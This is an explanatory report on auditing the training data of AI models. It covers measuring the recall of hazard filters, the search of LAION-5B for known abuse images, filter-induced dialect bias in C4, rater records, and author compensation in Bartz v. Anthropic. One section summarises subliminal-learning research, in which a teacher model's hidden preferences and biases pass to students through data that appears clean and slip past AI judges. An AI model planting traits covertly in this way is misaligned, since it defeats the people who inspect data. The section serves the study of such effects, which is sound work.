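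Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further post-training. If so, the cuts could affect only the new training, and any hacking ability K3 already had stayed in the model. An auditor who had read only that Moonshot removed cyber-related data might have expected the model to be much worse at hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in a direct test on three simulated computer networks, the model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

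Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself, though a person could do the same search. A method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics stopped it from using these passages, but no defence O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

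Filtering also doesn't reliably change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues note that some models other researchers trained on data without toxic text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A processing record that describes a toxicity filter is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

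Filtering could become more or less effective as models get larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which covers models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on proteins instead of words, found that filtering tended to affect larger models more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the same trend when removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. An auditor of a large model therefore has good reason to ask how many examples the filter missed.

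### Why the share removed says little

Suppose the developers of Alder and Birch each start with 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. Alder's filter catches 95% of the dangerous documents (its recall) and wrongly discards 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| Alder's documents | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,094,000 |
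| Kept | 5,000 | 9,899,901,000 | 9,899,906,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,999,900,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

Alder's developer can truthfully report that its safety filter removed 1% of the data, even though fewer than one in a thousand of the removed documents were dangerous.

Birch's filter looks for swear words, which appear in 1% of documents, dangerous or not. It removes 1,000 dangerous documents and leaves 99,000, about twenty times as many as Alder's filter leaves. Both developers can report that their safety filter removed 1% of documents, even though the filters performed very differently, so a reader learns nothing about safety from that statement.

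O'Brien and colleagues found that removing nearly twice as much midtraining data made almost no difference to a model's WMDP-Bio scores. They applied the same strict filtering to two models' pretraining data, then removed 9.36% of midtraining documents for one and 4.96% for the other. The models' average scores on the two versions of the benchmark were 29.9% and 30.4%, respectively.

### Why a random sample is not enough

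An auditor with content access might try to check Alder's filter by reading a random sample of the documents it kept. If a share p of those documents is dangerous, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Finding nothing dangerous in n documents therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous share is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

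A clean sample of 10,000 documents would put the share below 0.03%. In 9.9 billion documents, that still allows for about 3 million dangerous ones, thirty times as many as there were before filtering. To show that no more than 5,000 remain, the auditor would need:

n = 3 ÷ (5,000 / 9,899,906,000) ≈ 5.9 million documents

One person would need roughly 50 working years to read about 6 million documents at a minute each. All of them would have to be harmless, and if 5,000 dangerous documents remained, 95% of samples of this size would contain at least one. A classifier could read them instead, but if it had the same false-positive rate as Alder's filter, it would wrongly flag about 60,000 of them. It might also miss the same dangerous documents that the filter missed.

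A few hundred documents can affect a large model's behaviour, so an auditor might want a limit well below 5,000. That would require an even larger sample.

### What to ask for instead

Measuring a filter's recall directly takes far fewer documents. The auditor collects 1,000 documents already known to be dangerous, runs them through the filter and counts how many it catches. If it catches 950, the recall is 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

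To turn this into a number of remaining documents, the auditor also needs to know how many dangerous documents the filter removed. The number left is then:

remaining = removed × (1 − recall) / recall

For Alder, this gives 95,000 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 5,000. In practice, the auditor would have to estimate the 95,000 by sampling the discarded documents. A random sample of 100,000 would contain about 95 dangerous ones, enough to estimate the total to within about 20%. The auditor would read about a sixtieth as many documents as the random sample of kept documents required.

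This only works if the known dangerous documents resemble the ones in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98% for their list of terms, measured mainly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. When they added 1,027 web documents to the test, recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21%. But they had taken these documents from those the list had already flagged, so the list couldn't miss any of them, and a rise of this size is what one would expect. It gives no information about dangerous web pages that use none of the listed terms.

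Chen and colleagues had a similar problem: they had no labelled documents, so they tested all but one of their classifiers on examples written by an AI model. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. When they used a prompted classifier as a second check on real training data, the trained model's harmful knowledge increased slightly instead of falling. A processing record that gives a recall figure should therefore also describe the documents used to measure it.

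Auditors should also ask for samples from just above and just below the filter's threshold, where the classifier was least certain. These samples show where the developer drew the line between dangerous and harmless, which a single error rate doesn't. The choice of threshold can greatly change how much data is removed. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier removed about 5% of midtraining documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2% at 0.5.

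Some misclassified documents will score far from the threshold. For example, a filter tested only in English may give low scores to dangerous text in other languages. To find these documents, the auditor needs to search the kept data for terms, translations and descriptions of their own choosing, using the kinds of index that researchers use to look for test questions.

### Searching for known images in LAION-5B

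Searching training data works best when the searcher already has a list of what to look for. LAION-5B lists the addresses of over five billion images. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is illegal in most countries, so Thiel could not download the collection and look through it.

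Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints of known abuse images. Unlike the fingerprints described so far, many of these still match after someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. Thiel used LAION's safety scores to choose likely candidates and sent their URLs to services that compared the images with the databases. The search found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Many of the links had stopped working by then, so the true number was probably higher.

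A thousand images in over five billion is about one in every five or six million. By the rule of three, an auditor relying on random samples would have had to check roughly 17 million images without finding one of them to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

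Thiel could do this without LAION's help because the list of addresses was public. A developer with a private collection could allow the same check by giving its manifest, with suitable fingerprints, to a child-protection organisation. The result would be much stronger evidence than a written description of how the developer removes illegal content, which developers provide under the EU's template for public summaries.

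The method finds only images already in a database. It is also much less useful for dangerous knowledge, since anyone can put the same facts into different words.

### Traits that pass between models

Content inspection can fail completely when another AI model produced the data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

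1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They have it continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

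Someone who read all of the student model's training data would find only numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that handle images.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it occurred only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard text as in training, but in only 13% without that text. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

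Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a fully retrained student named the cat 3% of the time, while one with the smallest possible add-on named it 87% of the time. But more data strengthened the effect, and full retraining could also pass on the preference, given orders of magnitude more data than a small add-on needed. Developers often train on very large amounts of AI-written text, so they can't assume that full retraining protects them. However, these experiments passed on preferences, which are very different from capabilities such as attacking a network.

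*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. An auditor therefore needs lineage records that identify the teacher, its version and its base model. The records should also include the instructions the teacher was following, because the teacher in the owl experiment was an ordinary model with one unusual instruction. Many narrative summaries use the label "synthetic data", which provides none of this information.

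Lineage should also cover models that only selected or rated the data. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers started with an existing set of paired answers, one preferred to the other. They instructed a model to hold a certain bias and kept the pairs where the instruction most increased its leaning towards the preferred answer. Student models trained on those pairs acquired the bias. The instructed model had written none of the data, so a record of who wrote each answer would have missed its influence.

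Inspecting the data can sometimes help. In another variant, the teacher answered ordinary questions, and the researchers removed every answer in which an AI judge could detect the bias. The bias still passed to students, even to some with a different base model. Later work found faint traces of the bias that people and AI judges could often recognise in the data.

An auditor can use a model's lineage to decide which teacher models to examine, and so which faults to test for in the student. Lineage doesn't show that a trait has passed from teacher to student, but without it the auditor would have to guess which of many possible traits to look for, and a simple test might miss the right one. For example, many of Feng and colleagues' student models named "Qwen", the model they were built on, as their favourite animal, but brought up the teacher's animal when asked for a short story.

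### Disclosing without pointing to hazards

The public list that let Thiel search LAION-5B also gave everyone else the addresses of illegal images. Documentation of dangerous text has the same problem. A list that singles out the most hazardous sources helps people find them, and a manifest of everything a filter removed would be worse.

Researchers in this field already hold some material back. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code, but not the documents they removed. Only people who register can get the 24,453 papers behind the WMDP-Bio test, and its developers have not published their list of filter terms.

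Much of this text is available in scientific journals, so the danger of releasing it lies more in the sorting than in the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to restoring a filtered model's knowledge may be finding good training data, and they note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A list of removed documents, ranked by the classifier's score, would spare an attacker much of that search. Publishing complete manifests from before and after filtering would have a similar effect, because anyone could compare them to see what was removed.

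Secrecy also protects developers whose filters don't work. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, how they removed it or how they checked the result. Developers could publish much of this without helping an attacker, including the filter's general subject, its recall, the kind of documents used to measure recall, the number of documents removed, and the model's test scores with and without filtering. They could share the documents themselves, their filter scores and the lists of terms with an accredited auditor or a government institute such as UK AISI in a secure setting.

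Biosecurity researchers have proposed a similar division for biological data. They would grade datasets by risk, as laboratories are graded by biosafety level, so that most data would stay open and only the most hazardous would need controlled access. Developers can draw such lines in different places. In the research on protein models, filters ranged from removing all viral proteins and their close relatives to removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Removing viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins but not others.

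If biological data were graded, a developer could state publicly that it had used none above a certain level, and an auditor could check this against the manifest without reading the data. That would work for scientific databases, whose curators could assign the grades. Nobody is likely to grade billions of web pages by hand, so an auditor would still have to rely on the filter's measured recall and on searching the text for those pages.

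## Tracing bias back to the data

Filters can also remove text that nobody meant to exclude, and a model trained on what remains may work less well for some groups of people. Bias here means a consistent difference in how a model describes, understands or serves groups. An investigator first has to define the difference in measurable terms, including which groups are being compared, on what task and how much the results differ. For example, *Location Not Found* (2026) tested multilingual models on questions about countries that share a language. On average, 17.5% of responses gave the correct local answer but added US norms that the question didn't call for.

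Training data could produce a disparity like this in several ways, and each needs a different record to detect it.

| Possible cause | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| The sources contain little text by or about the group | Composition by language, region and source, before filtering |
| A filter removed much of that text | The same figures after each filter, with the filter's rules |
| The text describes the group in a narrow or hostile way | Samples that an investigator can search and read |
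| Raters preferred answers that favour another group | Who the raters were and what they were told |

The distinction matters because a developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, but finding more text in a rare dialect may take years.

### A word list and a missing dialect

The best-known case concerns C4, a collection of 365 million web documents on which Google trained its T5 models. C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list, sorting the documents by dialect with a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data.

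| Variety of English | Share removed by the list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Much of the removed text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. They also read a sample of removed documents that mentioned the word "gay" and found that 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

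To see how much of this a reader could learn from the finished dataset, suppose Alder's developer collects 10 million documents, 1% of them in a minority dialect, and the filter removes 42% of the dialect documents and 6% of the rest.

| Alder's documents | Dialect | Other | Total | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 | 1.00% |
| Removed | 42,000 | 594,000 | 636,000 | 6.60% |
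| Kept | 58,000 | 9,306,000 | 9,364,000 | 0.62% |

Only 0.62% of the documents Birch's developer collects are in the dialect. Its filter removes 6% of documents whether or not they are in the dialect, so the dialect's share of the finished dataset is still 0.62%. A description of the finished data would give the same figure for both models, so a reader couldn't learn from it that Alder's filter is faulty and Birch's sources contain too little of the dialect.

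In general, if a dialect starts with share s, and a filter removes a fraction a of it and a fraction b of everything else, the new share is:

s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Most developers apply several filters in a row, and the losses compound. Three filters with the same rates as Alder's would cut the dialect's share from 1% to 0.24%.

As with safety filters, the total removed, 6.4% for Alder and 6% for Birch, is little help. Developers who report on filtering often give only such totals. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports discarding around half of its documents for not being English, 24% of the remainder for low quality and 12% as duplicates. Those figures are useful, but they don't show which English speakers' writing the language filter removed.

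*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that African American English made up 0.11% of C4's documents before the word list was applied and 0.07% after, so the dialect would have been very rare even without the list. C4's makers had already dropped pages that a language detector was less than 99% confident were in English, and their other filters had cut the 1.1 billion documents identified as English to 395 million, so the 0.11% does not measure the dialect's share of the raw web. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. Earlier filters may therefore account for some of the dialect's scarcity in C4, but settling this would require figures for each filtering step.

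### What the filters favour

Filters that score a page's "quality" are less crude than word lists, but they also favor some kinds of pages over others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined ten filters using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran the filters on another page from each site.

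The language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to Eastern Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe, although another detector had already classified all of them as probably English. Some of the removed pages contained product names and place names that CLD2 misidentified as another language. Others had a translation beside the English text.

The filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. A page's topic affected the filtering more than most other characteristics did. Some filters were trained to prefer pages that Reddit users or Wikipedia editors had linked to. These filters gave high scores to news sites and low scores to the pages of estate agents and home inspectors.

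Two of the filters used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, but they used different methods, and their scores across topics had a correlation of only 0.38. A developer who reports filtering for similarity to Wikipedia should therefore also report the method and the threshold.

More recent work suggests that these problems persist. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that typical filtering pipelines still remove minority dialects and languages with little online text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran C4's word list and three other filters on English sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people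 who aren't transgender). These rates are much higher than C4's removal rates, partly because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged.

The filters' results also differed. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences in this set that mentioned Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier from Dolma, the pretraining dataset of Ai2's first OLMo model, flagged 8.1%. A summary could describe both as "filtering for harmful content".

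### From the data to the model's answers

A skewed dataset doesn't prove that the data caused a disparity in the output. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to a cause in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They asked the first OLMo model to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would eat or wear, then searched Dolma for documents that mentioned both the item and the culture. They counted an item as memorised if it was linked to one culture far more strongly than to the others.

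By this measure, 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes were memorised. Many of the rest were generic, such as T-shirts, or borrowed from another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. Cultures that appeared more often in the data had more memorised items, and some rare cultures had none. Li and colleagues could do this analysis only because other researchers had indexed Dolma for searching. A list of Dolma's sources would not have included information about individual foods or clothes.

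Tracing bias through pretraining data alone can also give the wrong answer. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues counted gendered words near the names of 220 occupations in samples from Dolma (*How Far Can Bias Go?*, 2024). Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base OLMo model slightly exaggerated this imbalance, but the final, post-trained version over-represented women in most occupations.

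Thaler and colleagues found a likely explanation in the later training data. The worked examples were less male-dominated than Dolma, and in the preference data, the preferred answers were more balanced than the rejected ones. An auditor who had only the pretraining records would have predicted a bias in the opposite direction. But some of the change may come from the test itself, since the base model completed sentences while the later versions answered questions.

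*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In a small OLMo 2 model, stereotyped preferences formed within the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training changed them little. These preferences correlated with how often the stereotyped words occurred together in the model's training text. But Yahia and colleagues mostly measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, while Thaler and colleagues counted words in text the model wrote. A model may keep an association from pretraining and still learn to write more balanced text. An investigator needs records of every training stage to tell which kind of bias the data could explain.

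Yahia and colleagues also compared models trained on 25 different data mixtures. Keeping only the tenth of documents that one quality classifier ranked highest raised a stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 with another. They conclude that a filter's effect depends on the data it filters. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the same score varied by 3.94 points across ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random seed. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points. No description of the data could have explained those differences, so an auditor should be slow to blame the data for a small disparity in a single model.

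Political slant seems to follow the data more closely. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed. The positions in the three pretraining datasets were very similar, though, so the comparison can't show what positions a model would express after training on data with a different slant.

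*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to look for the origins of a model's moral judgements in six languages. It gives another reason not to treat matching training text as the cause of an answer. Text from the later training stages may match because it has the same explanatory style as the answer, and the model may have learned the moral view elsewhere.

### Who rated the answers

Preference training teaches a model its raters' judgements, so an investigator needs to know who the raters were and what they were asked. This record can be short, as Stranisci and colleagues' own study shows. Two undergraduate linguistics students, a man and a woman interning with the research team, judged 500 sentences. They decided whether to remove each sentence and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They agreed on 85% of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those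 the filters flagged.

These few details change how to interpret the 88.5%, which comes from two students at one research group. They had to weigh the costs of removal, and raters who were asked only whether a sentence was toxic might have removed more. The sample also deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general.

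A rater's background doesn't determine their judgments. Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics. They mostly agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, but their agreement on whether it reinforced stereotypes was no better than chance. A developer who published only the majority rating would hide this disagreement.

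*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) found no significant evidence linking biases in Bengali sentiment models to the gender, religion or nationality of the people who made their datasets. A link is still possible, but the result suggests that demographic details alone won't explain much. The rating instructions are at least as important, and publishing them exposes nobody's personal details. When an AI model did the rating, the equivalent record is its name, version and prompt.

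### Why documents rarely have demographic labels

Tracing bias back to the data would be easier if a manifest listed each author's ethnicity and gender, but web pages seldom include this information. Even among sites with an "about" page, Lucy and colleagues could link only 63.2% to a country. Domain endings such as .uk would have identified the country for about 10%.

Software can estimate a document's dialect, but often inaccurately. Deas and colleagues checked the dialect classifier behind the C4 findings against the judgments of their three native speakers. Among documents to which the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being African American English, the speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7%. Among those given a probability of at least 90%, they found them in only 23%. Many of the misclassified documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate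 for C4 therefore applies to documents that the classifier assigned to the dialect, which are not quite the same as documents written in it.

Labels can also be intrusive. Dodge and colleagues considered it "both infeasible and ethically questionable" to determine an author's identity, and Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender for similar reasons. A manifest of guesses about the ethnicity or sexuality of millions of named bloggers would be dangerous to keep and even more dangerous to publish.

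Language, region and source are safer categories because they describe a text or website instead of a person, and a developer can report them as totals. Region still takes work to determine. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three large image datasets and found locations in the images' metadata and web addresses too unreliable to use. They instead used a language model to infer locations from the captions, which required distinguishing, for example, Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts. The US, the UK and Canada accounted for 48% of the located images with English captions, and African countries for 3.8%.

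A language field, like the one in the EU's template for public summaries, can't replace a region field. South America accounted for 1.8% of locations in Basu and colleagues' English captions but 26.4% in the Spanish ones, so a figure for Spanish would not show how much came from Spain. Including a language also doesn't guarantee that the data covers its speakers' culture. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) cites a study in which six models built for Indian languages matched Indian values no better than Western models did.

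### The least an investigator needs

To separate the possible causes of a disparity, an investigator needs at least:

- the data's composition by language, region and source, before and after each filter
- the filter rules, including word lists, reference texts and thresholds
- who the raters were and what they were told
- searchable samples of the text that was kept and the text that was removed

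A source list covers only part of the first item. In Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, Yacine Jernite proposed, as a minimum standard, that all AI developers record the data sources used in each dataset. He described this as necessary but not enough for full accountability.

Composition figures needn't take much work, because a developer can estimate them from samples. With 10,000 random documents from before Alder's filter and 10,000 from after it, the fall from 1% to 0.62% would have a margin of error of about 0.25 points, small enough to show that the fall was real. Detecting the fall from 0.11% to 0.07% in C4 would take about 45,000 documents from before filtering and 45,000 from after. A classifier can easily label that many, though its mistakes would add to the error. Sampling works here because even a rare dialect is far more common than the dangerous documents in Alder's data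 were. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) shows that a small project can publish such figures. It compares the topics in its data before and after filtering and shows that the filter increased the share of text about food.

Someone also has to read the samples, because counting them doesn't show whether a text is a community's own writing or an imitation of it. Deas and colleagues' raters judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were corporate social media posts that used the dialect to sell things. The raters also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes. A developer who tried to raise the dialect's share by adding more text of this kind could make the model worse.

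The composition figures, filter rules and rater information can be public because they don't identify individual documents or people. The samples may contain private or abusive text, so researchers could search them through a controlled tool like the one for ROOTS.

### Contents and reasons

Will Orr would consider much of this irrelevant. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (October 2026), he argued that knowing a dataset's contents gives little insight into why they were included or how anyone could contest them. The reasons behind collection and filtering determine whose data a model learns from. Developers usually make these decisions piecemeal, then write documentation that presents them as an orderly sequence, so readers can't see that the developer could have decided otherwise. In Orr's view, more detailed lists of contents would not fix this.

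Researchers have still found serious problems by examining a dataset's contents alone. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model built on T5 associated the word "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. They then counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, which suggests that a different choice of sources might reduce it. They had not shown that the text caused the model's bias, but they had found a promising lead without knowing why the data had been chosen. Thaler and colleagues' findings on 220 occupations and Basu and colleagues' findings on missing African images also came from contents alone.

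The word list supports Orr's argument better. The finished C4 was enough to show that African American English was rare, but showing the list's effect required a second version of the dataset. The list's history then made it much harder to defend. A search engine had used it to avoid suggesting certain words, which hid no pages, whereas C4's makers used it to delete every page containing any of those words. Dodge and colleagues cite a journalist for that history.

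Recording a reason can take only a couple of sentences. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking websites on which certain words appeared too often. It gives the thresholds and explains that the corpus's developers set them by hand, preferring to catch harmful sites even if this meant blocking many harmless ones. Knowing this reason, a critic can argue that the developers struck the wrong balance.

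However, developers' reasons are harder to check than a dataset's contents. If developers tidy up their account of what they did, as Orr says, they can tidy up their motives too. A dated note from when the developer adopted a rule would be more credible than an explanation written for publication. Archives keep their collecting policies in a similar way, and *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) recommends that dataset makers do the same. The NTIA also quotes advice from the consulting firm Accenture that finding the source of a bias should involve tracing developers' decisions as well as reviewing the data.

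Orr's argument is strongest for text that never entered the dataset. Developers run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers choose pages. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 had only 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, even though India has many millions of English speakers. Indian sites may use servers abroad, or the crawler may have favoured pages with many links. Composition figures from before filtering would show the same shortage in both cases, so developers should document the crawler's rules along with the filter rules and explain in a sentence why they chose the crawler's rules.

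## Paying the people whose work was used

Figures on training data by language and region can show that a dialect is missing, but nobody could use them to calculate what a developer owes a particular novelist. How much more detail she needs depends on the payment scheme.

Suppose Alder's developer sets aside $3 million for the owners of 1,000 books, including a novelist who owns one of them. If every book earns the same amount, she gets $3,000. A collecting society, which gathers fees for many rightsholders, might instead divide the money by library loans. If her novel accounts for 0.02% of loans, she gets $600, whether or not Alder was trained on it. If her publisher licenses its whole list for one price, her share depends on her contract. Paying according to each book's effect on Alder's answers would require measuring that effect, and she might get $9,000 or nothing.

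| Scheme | Fields needed | Who supplies them | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy shared by general statistics | Developer's revenue; sales, loans or broadcasts of each work | Developer and collecting society | Popular works earn money even if no developer used them |
| Licence per catalogue | Titles covered, permitted uses, dates, price | Publisher, record company or agency | The catalogue includes works the supplier no longer controls |
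| Fixed sum per work | Proof of copying, an identifier for the work, its owners and their shares | Developer, public registries and claimants | Duplicates, confused editions, missing registrations, rival claims |
| Payment by influence | Training items, the model, a log of its outputs, a score linking them | Developer or an attribution company | Unstable scores; several copies of one text dilute its credit |

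### Levies and catalogue licences

A levy requires the least detail about training data. Many European countries have one for private copying. Buyers pay a small charge on devices such as phones, and collecting societies divide the proceeds. In December 2025, a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence for AI that would work similarly. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect and distribute royalties.

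If the royalty is a share of revenue, two developers with the same revenue owe the same amount, even if they trained on entirely different books. Audited accounts are then enough to calculate what each developer owes. Dividing the money is harder because book loans and sales measure popularity. A bestseller that no developer used would earn more than an obscure manual that all of them used, and people who write mainly on web forums have no sales to count.

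Catalogue licences need a list of titles, which the supplier usually has already. They also suit developers, who rarely want to bargain over single books. Anthropic argued in the lawsuit described below that it could never have negotiated individual deals. The judge found that every AI company shown in the evidence to have bought books paid a blanket price, a price that varied by subject, or the ordinary retail price.

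The list of titles can still be wrong. Rights often return to the author when a book goes out of print, and a publisher with old records might license a book it no longer controls. A catalogue licence also covers only the copies the supplier hands over. It doesn't show whether the same book is in the developer's web crawl.

### The books Anthropic downloaded

The largest test of paying per work is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) describes how Anthropic obtained books from three pirate libraries. In early 2021, one of its co-founders downloaded 196,640 files from Books3. Anthropic then downloaded about five million from Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021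 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022. Before the PiLiMi download, its engineers compared that library's catalogue with LibGen's, and they took only the books they didn't already have.

Judge Alsup ruled that fair use, a US legal exception that allows some copying without permission, covered both training language models on the plaintiffs' books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. It did not cover downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, at least on the evidence so far. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), a jury could have awarded from $200 to $150,000 per work, or nothing if Anthropic had won. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, and Anthropic promised to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the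 pirated files.

The settlement therefore pays for downloading, not training. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was used to train any language model it had released commercially. If that is right, a complete manifest of Claude's training data would not have revealed any of these copies. The authors needed a separate record of what Anthropic had acquired.

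The quality of that record also determined which authors could claim. Alsup let the owners of LibGen and PiLiMi books sue as a group, or class, but refused a similar class for Books3. LibGen had a catalogue listing each book's title, author, edition, publisher, year, ISBN (the standard book number) and fingerprint. Books3 had only filenames, some as vague as "math". Another 1,284 files were empty and 3,750 were incomplete. Alsup concluded that identifying the titles and authors would be too difficult.

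A novelist who finds her book in Books3 can therefore show that Anthropic downloaded it, but that alone would not have brought her into the class because Books3, unlike the other collection of pirated books, had no manifest.

### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Alsup certified the class on condition that the authors' lawyers file a list of the works. He required the list to include each work's title, author, publisher, copyright registration number, registered author, registered claimant, and ISBN or ASIN (Amazon's product number), but not how Anthropic had used the work.

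Anthropic handed over about seven million files, and the lawyers used them to compile the Works List. *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*, on the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, explains where each field came from. The lawyers found ISBNs in the books' text, the pirate libraries' catalogues and the copyright registrations. They took the registered title, author and claimant from the US Copyright Office, and the publisher mainly from commercial databases of ISBNs.

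A book had to meet three conditions:

- It had an ISBN or ASIN.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of first publication.
- The registration predated Anthropic's download or came within three months of first publication.

Owners who register by the deadlines can seek damages within a range fixed by law without proving what they lost, and a court can presume that the facts on the registration certificate are true.

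Most of the files did not qualify for the settlement. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* reports, citing the official website, that about 3 million were duplicates and 2.5 million were in languages other than English, most without a US registration. The remaining 1.5 million were in English, but many were registered late or not at all. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of files.

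This excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had certainly copied. According to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025), some discovered that their publishers had never registered their books, although their contracts required it. Eight Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen the list or the class. The court refused, partly because owners of unlisted works can still sue Anthropic separately.

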